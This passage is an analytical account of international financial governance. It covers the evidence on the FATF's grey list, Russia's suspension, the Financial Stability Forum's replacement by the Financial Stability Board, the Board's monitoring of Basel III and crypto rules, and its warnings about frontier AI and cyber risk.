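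To isolate the effect of listing, Kida and Paetzold built a set of 2,842 variables from measures such as exchange rates, credit ratings and American interest rates. They used a statistical method called lasso to select the variables that helped predict either capital flows or listings, and controlled for those. This is a sensible way to avoid hand-picking controls, but missing data left only 28 listed countries, and the quarters around a listing made up 0.7% of the observations. The estimate also ranged from 4.8% to 8.2% of GDP depending on how many quarters around the announcement they counted.

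Lagarda and Verastegui's study covers more listed countries, 45 out of 86, and has data up to 2024. Using a method similar to the IMF's, they find that inflows fall by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, between a sixth and a third of the IMF's estimate. They also compare flows just before and just after each announcement, reasoning that a bank's risk settings can change overnight but a country's economy does not, and find a drop of 1.2–1.4 percentage points. This comparison leaves out anything banks did in anticipation, so the total drop could be larger. Only 40–70% of the lost inflow came back after a country left the list, probably because a closed correspondent account is expensive to reopen.

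Some researchers dispute that market pressure makes countries comply. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) re-examined Morse's result with the full set of listed countries, and the effect on capital flows disappeared. The newer estimate makes it hard to believe that the true effect is zero, but a cost of one or two percent of quarterly GDP is much smaller than the figure finance ministers usually hear.

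The effect on legislation is easier to see. Fewer than ten countries had laws against financing terrorism in 2001, by Morse's count. About 20 had strong ones in 2009, and more than 100 did in 2015. A binding UN Security Council resolution had ordered every state to pass such a law in September 2001, but most of the strong laws came only after the FATF, whose rules are not binding, resumed public listing in 2010. Morse's statistical analysis also found that listing significantly increased the number of states that criminalized terrorist financing.

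These two bodies of evidence can both be right. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), a paper from La Trobe University in Australia, describes how businesses used the threat of economic damage to push governments to reform, and how governments used it to weaken opposition to new laws. A minister who expects to lose 7.6% of GDP will legislate even if the real loss would have been 2%. So part of the FATF's authority depends on governments continuing to believe the larger estimate.

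### Objections to the lists

Most of the listed countries had no part in writing the rules. Morse calls this "a very unequal system" and says the FATF early on used coercion to bring in countries that had no say in the standards. The FATF has since given outsiders a larger role in applying the rules. Experts from all the regional bodies can join the groups that review listed countries, and each group has one chair from the FATF and one from the regions. FATF members also face the same ratings as everyone else. These arrangements address unequal treatment better than lack of representation, because the full members still set the standards on their own.

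Some of the harm from listing falls on poor people. When a bank decides that a small, poor country isn't worth the cost of compliance, it cuts off shopkeepers and migrant families along with any criminals. Lagarda and Verastegui find that the loss of inflows falls mainly on emerging and developing economies, and they cite research linking listing to lower development aid. Some of the money probably moves to informal dealers or cryptocurrencies, where the authorities see less of it, which would defeat the purpose of listing.

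The FATF has responded by changing which countries it lists. Its review group now prioritizes FATF members, high-income countries and countries with more than $10 billion in cash and bank deposits. The poorest states can stay off the active list unless they pose a significant risk, and those under review normally get two years to improve instead of one. The change should spare many small economies, but it doesn't help bank customers in the middle-income countries that remain on the list.

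A third complaint is that the FATF's reviews and lists produce laws without reducing crime. Ronald Pol, a New Zealand researcher, estimated in *Anti-money laundering* (2020) that the controls affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that complying with them costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. Both figures depend on a guess at how much criminal money exists, and counting only recovered money ignores crimes that the controls deterred. Still, nobody has produced a better estimate that is favorable to the system. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* found, in a preliminary result, that terrorism was still rising in listed countries three years after listing. That could mean that the reforms don't work, or that the FATF tends to list countries where terrorism is getting worse. Lagarda and Verastegui note that their results concern financial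 flows and do not show any reduction in laundering.

The FATF's main reply to this criticism has been the effectiveness ratings it added in its 2013 assessment method. They measure what police and courts do, including investigations, convictions and confiscations, which is closer to the goal of reducing money laundering than passing statutes is. But a country can convict more launderers without having less laundering.

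The FATF has never listed a G7 country, although it has put several of its other members on the grey list, including Argentina, Iceland, Turkey and South Africa. This is partly because rich countries usually have better laws and more investigators, but the scoring also helps them. The United States failed about ten recommendations in its 2016 evaluation, including the one on who owns companies, but it would have taken 15 to trigger a review. The count gives a gap in American company law the same weight as a gap in Iceland's, although far more of the world's money passes through American companies.

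*The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that member countries increasingly treat listing as a political tool. The FATF's rules leave some room for this, because a public statement needs consensus in the plenary, which includes both a country's friends and its rivals. Numerical thresholds limit bargaining, at least over which countries come up for review.

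### The suspension of Russia

On 24 February 2023, the day it put South Africa on the grey list, the FATF suspended Russia's membership, exactly a year after the invasion of Ukraine began. The FATF had previously threatened members over its own standards, including Austria in 2000 over anonymous savings accounts and later Turkey over its slowness to pass a law on terrorist financing. Russia's last evaluation, in 2019, had been broadly favourable. The FATF justified the suspension on the grounds that Russia's actions ran counter to the FATF's core principles on the security and integrity of the financial system.

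Russia lost its seat at the FATF, but it still has to meet the standards and pay its contributions, and it remains in the regional body for Eurasia. The Bank of Russia has continued to post FATF documents on its website, including the evaluation procedures of October 2024. Russian banks need correspondents in China, the Gulf and Central Asia, where the FATF's lists also matter, so Moscow has good reason to keep complying. In 2023 and 2024 Ukraine repeatedly pressed the FATF to blacklist Russia, but members did not agree.

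Critics can cite Russia's suspension as a precedent, because the FATF bases its claim to fairness on ratings and thresholds but suspended a member for conduct that neither measures. Letting Russia stay would also have had a drawback, since Russian officials would have continued to help judge other countries' financial integrity.

### The current round

The FATF began its fifth round of evaluations in 2024 and amended the procedures again in June 2026. According to the FATF, the round is meant to take six years, compared with an average of ten for earlier rounds. Countries now have three years to fix the problems that assessors find. The FATF (2022) warns that those that fail will automatically face further measures, which may include public criticism. The plenary normally debates two or three reports at each of its three meetings a year. That makes 36 to 54 reports in six years, which is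 just enough for 40 members if few evaluations are delayed.

The FATF continues to add countries to its grey list. Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina had joined it by June 2026, according to the trade publisher CeFPro. Iraq has to improve its investigations and its oversight of cash, and Bosnia has to improve its supervision of banks.

The priorities that ministers set in April 2024 run to 2026. Members' main commitment that year is labour, because the faster schedule needs more assessors from the same ministries. The United States will be a particular test because in March 2025 its Treasury dropped a requirement for American companies to report their real owners, a rule meant to fix one of the failures found in 2016. The FATF's plenary can demand a new report from a member that has weakened its laws since its last evaluation.

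## Why did the G20 replace the Financial Stability Forum with the Financial Stability Board?

Governments needed two attempts to create a lasting body for financial stability, whereas the FATF grew by renewing and widening a single mandate. In 1999 the G7 created the Financial Stability Forum, a regular meeting of senior officials who were supposed to spot the next financial crisis. They discussed many of the causes of the 2008 crisis in advance but did very little about them. By then large emerging economies were also refusing to follow rules that only rich countries had helped to write. In April 2009 the G20 leaders relaunched the Forum as the Financial Stability Board, with more members and specific duties for each of them.

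### A report after the Asian crisis

In 1997 and 1998, financial crises struck Thailand, Indonesia, South Korea and Russia. In September 1998, Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund, nearly collapsed. On 3 October, the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors asked Hans Tietmeyer, president of Germany's central bank, to recommend how the world's financial regulators should work together.

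Each international body covered one part of the system, an arrangement that a former member of the Financial Stability Forum called "a web without a spider at its center" in the World Economic Forum's *Why financial regulation is still failing* (2014). The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision wrote international rules for banks, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) wrote them for securities markets, and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) wrote them for insurers. The IMF monitored national economies.

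*International Cooperation and Coordination in the Area of Financial Market Supervision* (Tietmeyer, 1999) concluded that none of these bodies had enough information to judge the risks to the whole system. Supervisors checked whether each bank or insurer was sound, but nobody was responsible for assessing what would happen if they all got into trouble together.

"Sweeping institutional changes are not needed," Tietmeyer wrote, and proposed a forum that would meet about twice a year and report to the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors. Each G7 country would send one person each from its finance ministry, central bank and main supervisor. With the IMF, the World Bank, the standard setters and a few others, the forum would have 35 seats.

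Gordon Brown, then the British finance minister, had proposed going further and creating a global regulator with broad powers, but the idea found little support, least of all in Washington. The IMF thought the Forum's job was already its own. *How Global Watchdogs Missed a World of Trouble* (Blustein, 2012) is a history of the Forum based on its confidential minutes and interviews with scores of officials. In one interview, Andrew Crockett, head of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the Forum's first chair, recalled that Stanley Fischer, the IMF's second-in-command, had called it "unacceptable" for him to take the post. But G7 officials thought the IMF knew more about budgets than about banks, and they could not always control its staff and executive board.

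### A small club with a tiny staff

The ministers and governors approved Tietmeyer's plan in Bonn in February 1999, and the Forum first met in Washington on 14 April. Canada's finance minister, Paul Martin, had fought to include at least the G20 countries, but other G7 governments, especially the United States, wanted to keep nearly all the national seats. They invited Australia, Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Singapore later in 1999, with fewer seats each, and Switzerland in 2007. Tietmeyer had listed involving emerging markets more closely among the reform's aims, but no large emerging market had a seat when the 2008 crisis began.

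The Forum's secretariat in Basel never had more than the equivalent of 7.5 full-time staff, most of them on loan from governments and international bodies. It stayed small because the G7 did not want another independent staff like the IMF's. Observers sometimes blamed G7 stinginess, but the BIS paid the salaries, and Crockett told Blustein that it would have paid for many more people. According to Crockett, G7 officials also assumed that crises would happen only in the emerging world.

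### Power over the small

The Forum had no legal power, but in 2000 it put pressure on some small financial centres. A working group under John Palmer, Canada's superintendent of financial institutions, sorted offshore centres into three groups by the quality of their supervision. It put 25, including the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Panama, in the lowest group and warned that rich countries could restrict or prohibit transactions with them. Many of these centres hurried to improve their supervision, and the Forum withdrew the list in 2005. The FATF had also blacklisted some of them in 2000, so the Forum probably deserves only part of the credit.

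Members were unwilling to threaten larger economies in this way. In April 2000 the Forum picked 12 existing international standards, on subjects from banking supervision to bankruptcy, and urged all countries to adopt them. IMF and World Bank teams would assess the results, but countries could decline the assessment or keep it secret. The Forum hoped that investors would reward countries that complied. In September Tim Geithner, then a senior US Treasury official, complained that "markets are not paying attention to the standards", and the Forum responded by distributing about 10,000 booklets.

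Blustein thinks the 12 standards may have been the Forum's most important accomplishment, because some emerging economies took them seriously and later weathered the 2008 crisis better than rich ones. However, a study of Southeast Asia found much "mock compliance", and the United States did not accept an assessment until after the crisis began.

The United States also limited the Forum's role. Randal Quarles, who attended as a Treasury official under George W. Bush, told Blustein that the US saw such bodies as places to talk, so that nobody abroad could claim to have obtained a commitment from its government. European proposals to look harder at hedge funds, credit rating agencies and insurers came to nothing. Within a few years of the Forum's founding, the US had lost interest in it. The Forum kept meeting but did little between meetings.

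### What the Forum saw before 2008

Blustein's minutes and notes contain some very good questions and warnings. In March 2002 Jürgen Stark, a German central banker, asked whether the United States had a housing bubble. About a year later Alastair Clark of the Bank of England asked who now held the risk on the loans that banks were selling. In September 2005 the secretariat warned that large banks using similar risk models might all try to sell at once. A year later it told members that the good times "may be approaching a turning point".

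The members met again in Frankfurt on 29 March 2007, after about two dozen American mortgage lenders had gone bankrupt or closed within weeks. Randall Kroszner, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, told them that the riskiest type of loan made up only 7–8% of American mortgages and that there was little sign of trouble spreading. The minutes don't record anyone objecting to his assessment.

Members heard the good warnings alongside others about bird flu, trade talks, a dollar collapse and Chinese banks, most of which never caused a financial crisis, so the good ones were harder to pick out then than they are now. Many members found the meetings boring. The Forum worked by consensus and never voted on matters of substance. In public statements, it regularly described conditions as "generally benign". Federal Reserve officials were confident that markets would discipline themselves, and the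 Federal Reserve's vice chairman, Roger Ferguson, chaired the Forum from 2003 to 2006. Blustein found no sign that Ferguson favoured any member, but also none that he used his position to press harder on American problems.

In its notes, the secretariat was already more worried than the officials who read them, though more staff might have sharpened its warnings. Members did not have to act on those warnings, and the United States, which was best placed to judge American mortgages, was reassuring the others. Svein Andresen, who ran the secretariat of both the Forum and the Board, later told the trade publication Risk.net that the Forum had "failed miserably" to deal with known weaknesses (*FSB's predecessor 'failed miserably' ahead of crisis*).

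The Forum did better once the crisis had started. In spring 2008 it published a report that shaped much of the G20's later programme. The Forum's chair, Mario Draghi, then governor of the Bank of Italy, hoped it would also help countries coordinate their responses. But two weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed that September, the Forum had to abandon a meeting because too few members came.

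### From Washington to Pittsburgh

At their Washington summit in November 2008, the G20 leaders called for a larger Forum. In March 2009 the Forum agreed to admit the rest of the G20, Spain and the European Commission. The leaders announced its new name and broader mandate in London on 2 April. They could do this within five months of the Washington summit because the Forum already had a chair, an office and a host willing to pay.

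According to the Financial Stability Board (2009), the new body kept the Forum's tasks of looking for weaknesses in the financial system and sharing information. It also took on new ones, such as reviewing the work of the standard setters, planning for the failure of large international banks and running early warning exercises with the IMF. The bigger change was that each member country or territory promised to implement international financial standards and undergo periodic peer reviews, which would draw on the same IMF and World Bank assessments that the United States had avoided.

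The Board started work immediately and wrote its charter over the summer. The leaders endorsed it at Pittsburgh on 25 September. Under the charter of the Financial Stability Board (2009), a plenary of all members decides by consensus, a steering committee directs work between plenary meetings, and the chair serves a three-year term, renewable once. The Forum had also decided by consensus, but the practice now applied to 24 countries and territories and two European institutions. Like the FATF's mandate, the charter has no legal force.

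The number of seats each member gets depends on the size of its economy and financial markets. Brazil, China, India and Russia each received three, like the G7 countries, while Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey received one each. By 2018, each of those five had two.

### Cannes, Los Cabos and a Swiss association

At Cannes in November 2011, the leaders asked for the Board to have an "enduring" organisational basis and a different steering committee. In January 2012 the Board enlarged the committee by 11 seats, bringing in finance ministry officials from the past, current and next G20 hosts and from the five countries with the most important financial sectors.

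The other changes came at Los Cabos, Mexico, in June 2012, when leaders endorsed an amended charter. The charter made the Board responsible for monitoring whether members carried out agreed reforms and allowed it to write its own standards where no other body was responsible. It also created a committee to oversee the budget, required public consultation on policy proposals and gave formal status to the regional groups through which non-members comment on the Board's work. The charter of the Financial Stability Board (2012) also calls for enough secretariat staff on open-ended contracts to preserve institutional memory, which the Forum had lost when its loaned officials went home.

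On 28 January 2013, in Zürich, the plenary turned the Board into an association under Article 60 of the Swiss Civil Code. This allowed the Board to sign agreements in its own name, and it signed one with the BIS the same day. The articles of association of the Financial Stability Board (2013) allow any member to leave at any time, and members can stay out of any decision that conflicts with their own laws. The Board's policies remain non-binding.

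| | Financial Stability Forum, 1999–2009 | Financial Stability Board, since 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | G7 finance ministers and central bank governors | G20 leaders |
| National members | G7, later five more | 24 countries and territories, plus EU institutions |
| Main tasks | Spot risks, share information, oversee responses | The same, plus review standard setters' work, fill gaps in the rules and monitor reforms |
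| Members' commitments | No formal ones | Implement standards and undergo peer review |
| Decisions | Consensus, by custom | Consensus, under the charter |
| Legal form | None | Swiss association since 2013 |
| Staff | At most 7.5 full-time equivalents | About 38 in 2025–26 |
| Funding | BIS paid salaries | BIS pays about 98% |

Russia is still on the FSB's membership list, but its officials have agreed not to attend meetings for now. The FATF had to suspend Russia to keep its officials out of meetings.

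### Who writes the rules

Bodies other than the Board write most of the rules for international finance. The Basel Committee still decides how much capital banks should hold, and IOSCO and the IAIS still write the standards for securities and insurance. Their chairs sit in the Board's plenary, along with the chairs of the international accounting body and two committees of central bankers. The standard setters report to the Board, but the Board's charter protects their independence and their existing reporting lines.

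The Forum relied heavily on the cooperation of standard-setting bodies such as IOSCO and the IAIS. When members raised conflicts of interest at credit rating agencies in March 2007, IOSCO had a task force working on the issue by the next meeting. But when they pressed the IAIS for data on how much risk insurers were taking over from banks, the answers were slow and inadequate.

The Board has somewhat more influence than the Forum had, mainly because it sets priorities and deadlines and reports progress to G20 leaders. In January 2013 the Financial Stability Board (2013) encouraged the Basel Committee and the committee on payment systems to write strong rules on the collateral that traders post against changes in the value of currency contracts. It also gave the international and American accounting boards until the end of the year to set out how they would bring their standards together,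 though it could not write the collateral rules or the accounting standards itself.

The Board does write standards on subjects that span several sectors or that no other body covers. The main example is its principles for closing a large failing bank in an orderly way, which involves bank supervisors, finance ministries, courts and often several countries. The Forum had discussed such failures for years without preparing for them.

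Much of the coordination happens because the same people hold several jobs. Three of the six heads of standard-setting and central bank bodies in the plenary in March 2026 also represented their own countries there. The governor of Sweden's central bank chairs the Basel Committee and a Belgian regulator chairs IOSCO's board, so both attend although neither Sweden nor Belgium is a member.

### Why the Board has no treaty

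Geithner, by then US Treasury secretary, called the Board a "fourth pillar" of the world economic system, alongside the IMF, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization. The other three were created by treaty, but the Financial Stability Board's *Report to the G20 Los Cabos Summit on Strengthening FSB Capacity* (2012) concluded that a treaty was not appropriate "at this juncture" and that the Board should stay flexible and under its members' control.

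The Board's membership also helps explain why it was not created by treaty. Its 70 member institutions include central banks and securities regulators that are often legally independent of their governments. Because states sign treaties, a treaty would have put foreign ministries and parliaments between the Board and the officials who do its work. It would also have needed the approval of the US Congress, where Quarles had feared trouble over much smaller commitments.

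A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2010) argued that the Board lacked legitimacy, independence and accountability, and that the G20 should replace it with an independent organisation outside the BIS. The Board has since added regional groups that bring in about 70 other jurisdictions, but these groups can only offer views and the members make the decisions, so the criticism about representation is still largely valid. However, the G7 had passed over the IMF in 1999 partly because it was too independent, and large economies were unlikely to choose a new independent body ten years later.

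### Why the BIS pays

The BIS earns substantial profits for the central banks that own it, and it was already paying for the Forum. Members could therefore expand the secretariat without asking their parliaments for money. In 2012 they decided not to introduce a membership fee.

The Financial Stability Board's *FSB Annual Financial Report* (2026) shows that the Board depends almost entirely on the BIS. In the year to March 2026 the Board cost 15.2 million Swiss francs, of which the BIS provided 14.9 million. The IMF and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority covered the rest. The BIS also employs most of the secretariat and provides offices, computers and accounting for free. The Board has no assets or income of its own, and it does not pay its chair, currently Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England.

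This protects the Board from a danger that the FATF faces, because no government can put pressure on it by withholding dues. The BIS could do so by withholding its funding, but it is unlikely to try, since the governors of many of the central banks that own the BIS also sit on the Board. The funding agreement runs to January 2028 and renews for five years at a time unless either side gives at least a year's notice, so notice to stop the next renewal would have to come by January 2027.

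## Does the Financial Stability Board get its standards carried out, and is its authority fading?

The Board has secure funding, but members that ignore its standards face no penalty. Members have adopted most of the reforms they agreed in the first years after the 2008 crisis, though often late. They have been slower with newer ones, and by autumn 2025 the United States still had not put the last part of the bank capital rules into force.

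### What the Board can ask of its members

FSB members have promised to implement international standards, undergo peer reviews and disclose how far they comply. The FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms* calls the reviews an obligation of membership, although the Board's decisions are not binding.

A country peer review covers one member, and a thematic review covers one subject across all members. A standing committee of the Board discusses each draft report. Unlike an FATF evaluation, neither kind of review can put a country on a list.

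The Board also relies on IMF and World Bank teams, which examine a country's banks, supervisors and crisis plans under the Financial Sector Assessment Program. In 2010 the IMF made the financial stability part compulsory for 25 economies with especially important financial sectors. The assessors can recommend changes but cannot order them.

For many reforms, the Board publishes tables showing which members have adopted them, and members supply much of the information about themselves. The Basel Committee monitors its own standards more strictly. It publishes a dashboard of progress and, since 2012, has checked whether each member's rules match the agreed text and how much any differences matter.

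The Board's annual list of globally important banks has the most direct effect on firms. Each year since 2011, the Board and the Basel Committee have identified 29 or 30 banks whose failure could disrupt the world's financial system. National regulators require these banks to have more shareholders' money than other banks, and also to have debt that the authorities can wipe out or turn into shares if the bank fails.

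The Board has had less success with similar lists for other firms. It published one for insurers in 2013, suspended it from 2020 and dropped it in 2022, after the insurance supervisors had written a framework for their whole sector. In 2014 and 2015 it consulted on a way to identify important firms that are neither banks nor insurers. It did not take the idea further, according to the FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025).

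### The 2025 review of crypto rules

India's G20 presidency asked the Board in 2023 to coordinate rules for crypto-assets. That July the Board finished two sets of recommendations, one for crypto markets in general and one for global stablecoins, which are tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually against the dollar. It promised to check by the end of 2025 how members had carried them out, and South Africa's presidency then asked to see the result. The subject was becoming more urgent, as crypto-assets were worth about $4 trillion in August 2025, almost double their value a year earlier.

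Arthur Yuen of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority led the review team. Its other 12 members came from eight countries, the European Central Bank, the IMF and the World Bank. The Board asked for public comments in February 2025, and the team sent the Board's members a questionnaire. The team met online with non-members from the regional groups in June and with outside stakeholders in London in July. The standing committee discussed the draft in September, and the Board published the report on 16 October.

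The United States did not answer the FSB's questionnaire, although two American officials were on the team. Congress was passing a stablecoin law and a presidential working group was about to report, so the team relied on public documents instead, according to the FSB (2025).

The team counted the European Union as one jurisdiction and included ten non-members that had volunteered. Eleven of 28 jurisdictions had final rules to address financial stability risks from crypto firms. Another eight were consulting on rules or finishing them, three had partial rules, and six had none, including China and Saudi Arabia, which ban crypto activity. Only five of 29 had final rules on stablecoins: the EU, Hong Kong, Japan, the Bahamas and Bermuda.

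In the crypto count, six of the 18 members had final rules, compared with five of the ten non-members that volunteered. Governments with progress to show are more likely to volunteer, so the comparison makes non-members look better than they are as a group. The result is still awkward for members that have promised to lead by example.

Even among the finished rules, many did not fully cover lending or trading with borrowed money, and few of those for stablecoins matched the Board's recommendations on capital and on what happens if an issuer fails. Most countries had started with rules against money laundering, then added consumer protection, and addressed financial stability last. The FATF's lists may help explain that order, although laundering rules are also older and easier to extend to a new kind of firm.

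The report ends with eight recommendations, five for governments and three for the Board and other international bodies. None names a country or sets a deadline, and one is for governments to assess their cross-border crypto business "at the appropriate time". The report's tables show which countries are behind, but those countries face no further action.

The follow-up is more work by the Board. One recommendation called for a study of stablecoins issued in several countries at once, and in October 2026 the Board sent the G20 a note on cross-border stablecoin risks. The note also proposes more support for countries carrying out the 2023 recommendations, according to *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026).

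### Why the Board rarely names offenders

The Board once tried to name uncooperative countries. From 2010 it checked how well some 60 jurisdictions met standards on cooperation and information-sharing between financial supervisors. In November 2011 it named two as non-cooperative, Libya and Venezuela. Libya was emerging from a civil war, and neither country was a financial centre.

The exercise had little room to grow. It tested only cooperation, so a country with weak banking rules could pass if it answered other supervisors' requests. Banks had no standing instruction to treat a country differently if the Board named it, whereas many had already built the FATF's lists into their systems. The gaps that worry the Board now are mostly among its own members, and because the plenary works by consensus, a member would in effect have to agree to its own listing.

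### How much of the post-2008 programme members have adopted

The review of implementation monitoring gives the fullest account of adoption. The Board sent its first report from the review to the G20 in October 2025, and most of the table below is based on it, with the crypto figures added.

| Reform | How far members have adopted it | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Basel III bank rules of 2010 | Most, often well after the deadline | Few |
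| Final Basel III rules of 2017, due January 2023 | All but a few on lending risk, fewer on trading risk | United States, United Kingdom and several emerging economies |
| Loss-absorbing debt at global banks | All members that are home or key host to such banks, except one | Brazil |
| Powers to close a failing bank | Full set mainly in large centres such as the EU, UK and US | Temporary funding during the closure |
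| Powers to close insurers and clearing houses | Incomplete | Little information on clearing houses |
| Pay rules | Banks are ahead | Insurers and asset managers |
| Derivatives | Nearly complete | Regulators' use of the data that firms report |
| Investment funds and other non-banks | Uneven | Funds that promise quick withdrawals |
| Crypto-asset firms (2023) | 11 of 28 jurisdictions, including non-members | Lending and borrowed money |

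(A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller of a derivative and guarantees the trade.)

Members have carried out the earliest reforms most fully. The review attributes this to the financial crisis still being fresh when they agreed to those reforms, and to the pandemic later drawing regulators' attention elsewhere. It left out some of the newest reforms because members had had too little time to carry them out, so measuring too early doesn't fully explain the slowdown.

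The data behind the table are weaker than they look, because the reviewers did no new checking and drew on earlier reports, some of which rest on members' own answers. The Board regularly monitors only some of the 12 parts of its own main standard, on closing failing financial firms. It has had a method for assessing compliance with the standard at banks since 2016, but by October 2025 nobody had carried out such an assessment.

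IMF and World Bank teams reported gaps in the funding of bank closures as early as 2018, but the Board had still not examined this part of its standard comprehensively when the 2025 report pointed out the omission. The Board published a peer review on the subject a year later. According to the FSB's *Reports to the G20*, the reviewers concluded that more work is needed to keep the orderly closure of a large bank a credible option.

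In 2021 the Board concluded that the reforms for the largest banks had made those banks more resilient and brought society a net benefit. The new capital rules also helped contain the bank failures of 2023.

But when Credit Suisse, a bank on the Board's list, failed that March, the Swiss government arranged its sale to UBS instead of using the closure plan officials had spent years preparing. The Board judged its framework sound and recommended better preparation. Switzerland then proposed large reforms of its own. The review called it "far from ideal" that countries need a major crisis before they act.

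### The last Basel III rules

Basel III is the main set of international rules on how much capital and ready cash banks must hold. The Basel Committee published the first parts in 2010 and the last in 2017. The last part limits how far a bank can use its own risk models to reduce the capital it must hold. Under its "output floor", a bank's requirement cannot fall below a set share of what the standard formulas would require. Members were supposed to have the last part in force by January 2023.

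American regulators proposed their version in 2023 but failed to win public acceptance, and by October 2025 had announced no new timetable. Britain plans to start at the beginning of 2027. Britain and the EU have finished the rules on trading risk but postponed them, largely so that their banks would not face tougher requirements than American banks. India, Mexico, Brazil, Turkey, Argentina and Australia also had gaps, each in different parts of the package.

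The American gap in implementing Basel III matters most because American banks are so large, and it leads other countries to wait. In May 2025 the central bank governors and heads of supervision who oversee the Basel Committee, Americans included, unanimously reaffirmed that they expected everyone to implement Basel III in full and as soon as possible. By the review's estimate, the whole process will have taken nearly 20 years.

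### The Quarles review

South Africa's G20 presidency asked for the review because it worried that members' commitment was fading. In June 2025 the Financial Stability Board announced that Randal Quarles would lead the review. Quarles had once seen the Forum as a place to talk, and he later chaired the Board. Four plenary members, from Saudi Arabia, Germany, Japan and the BIS, worked with him.

In their interim report, they described a "concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation in recent years" but put off the question of why members were not doing what they had agreed. In *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Andrew Bailey (2025), the Board's chair, also wrote that the impetus to implement reforms might be weakening. He announced that the Board would move its effort from writing policy to monitoring and supporting its implementation.

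The second report was supposed to assess the Board's monitoring tools and recommend improvements. When it came out in October 2026, under the American presidency, the Board presented it mainly as a study of how it designs policy and whether that makes implementation easier. The question is reasonable, since governments may struggle with rules that are too complex or fit their banks badly. It also shifts some responsibility from the members who don't carry out the rules to the people who draft them.

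The Board published draft principles for modernising regulation and supervision at about the same time, also at the American presidency's request, meant to help members make their rules more efficient and better focused on risk. Bailey had asked G20 leaders a year earlier to modernise regulation "without compromising stability". Members that want lighter rules can now cite the Board, but the Board also gains some influence over changes that many of them would probably have made anyway.

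### Does the G20 still carry weight?

The Board depends on the G20 for political backing, which has become less effective. G20 leaders mentioned Basel III in their communiqués 27 times between 2009 and 2024, usually to welcome progress or call for full and timely implementation, but this didn't bring the American rules into force.

The G20's 2020 plan to make cross-border payments cheaper and faster is also going slowly. The Board reported in 2025 that the plan was unlikely to meet its 2027 targets, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB Publishes Consolidated Progress Report for G20 Roadmap on Cross-Border Payments*. In November 2026 the Board's *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary* again put the responsibility on national authorities and private firms.

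Yet the Board has fared better than most of the G20's other work. The United States kept the finance track when it cut the rest of the G20's programme, so the Board still has its main audience. The American presidency also asked the Board for reports on AI, modernisation, implementation and bank closures. These requests suggest that the United States has not given up on the Board, though it may value the Board more for advice than as a check on American rules.

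### The Board's work on AI

The Board has approached AI first as something that banks and insurers use. On 10 June 2026 it published draft "sound practices" for adopting AI responsibly and took comments over the summer. The final version, prepared for the G20 that autumn, has 12 practices. They are advice that financial institutions "should consider", as Hodge (2026) puts it in *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'*. Bailey has indicated that safe adoption will stay on the Board's agenda in 2027.

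Bailey's August 2026 letter to the G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, who were meeting in Asheville, North Carolina, treated the most capable AI models as a danger in their own right. It warned that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and cost of cyberattacks. The previous two letters had concentrated on the Middle East conflict and private credit, according to Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system*.

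Banks, insurers and exchanges often depend on the same cloud and software suppliers, so a single attack could hit many of them at once. Bailey urged firms to fix weaknesses faster and be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal" (empty machines). The letter also covered a more familiar risk, the high share prices of AI companies and the investments they and the large cloud providers make in one another, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026).

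Bailey also looked beyond the financial sector, warning that many countries lack effective procedures for managing how companies develop, release and deploy frontier models. In *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*, PYMNTS interpreted this as a call for testing and security checks before release. Bailey wrote that risks from frontier AI "will not respect national borders".

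The Board can do little itself to get AI models checked, because its members supervise banks, insurers and markets and have no general authority over the companies that build the models. They can make their own banks prepare, as the European Central Bank did when it told eurozone banks to submit plans by 31 October. Bailey had to hope that finance ministers would raise the need for checks on the models with the rest of their governments.

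### Authority of its own, or a form for what large members want?

Sceptics can explain most of the Board's record without assuming it has any authority. Members agree on its standards by consensus, so a large economy never has to accept one it opposes at the time. High adoption may show only that the Board wrote down what its members already wanted. When a large member later changes its mind, as the United States did on Basel III, the Board can do little more than publish a table and send a letter to the G20.

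The Board's defenders can argue that it helps governments adopt rules they want but would not adopt alone. A country that makes its banks hold more capital puts them at a disadvantage unless other countries do the same, so a shared standard and a public record of who has adopted it can make governments willing to act. Every member that was home to a globally important bank adopted the requirement for loss-absorbing debt, and by 2022 all the banks subject to the final requirement appeared to meet it. Few governments would have imposed such an expensive rule on their own largest banks without knowing that foreign rivals faced it too.

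This kind of authority depends on members believing that the others will follow. It works well while the biggest financial centres take part, but once one of them stops, the others have a reason to wait before applying the common standard. Britain and the EU, for example, postponed trading rules they had already written.

The Board's best evidence that it influences governments that did not shape its standards comes from smaller countries. The Bahamas, Bermuda, Nigeria and Thailand have no seat in its plenary, but all four had finished crypto rules by the time of the review. It is hard to tell how much of this the Board caused, because these countries may have wanted respectable rules to attract business, and Bermuda's first law dates from 2018, five years before the Board's recommendations.

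Better evidence of the Board's authority would be a large member that came to dislike a standard but carried it out because the others had. The 2025 review describes no such case. The American rules on bank capital could still become one, but a weak version adopted after ten years of delay would support the sceptics.

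## Why did international tax transparency stall in 2001 and advance after 2009?

Governments have tried twice to make tax havens share information with foreign tax offices, both times through the OECD. The first attempt lost American backing in 2001 and achieved little over the next eight years. The second began at the G20's London summit in April 2009, and 174 countries and territories now belong to the body that runs it. Because the two attempts shared a subject and a host, they come close to a controlled experiment on the effect of political support. But the second also had a narrower aim and started when rich countries badly needed revenue.

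### The tax haven list of 2000

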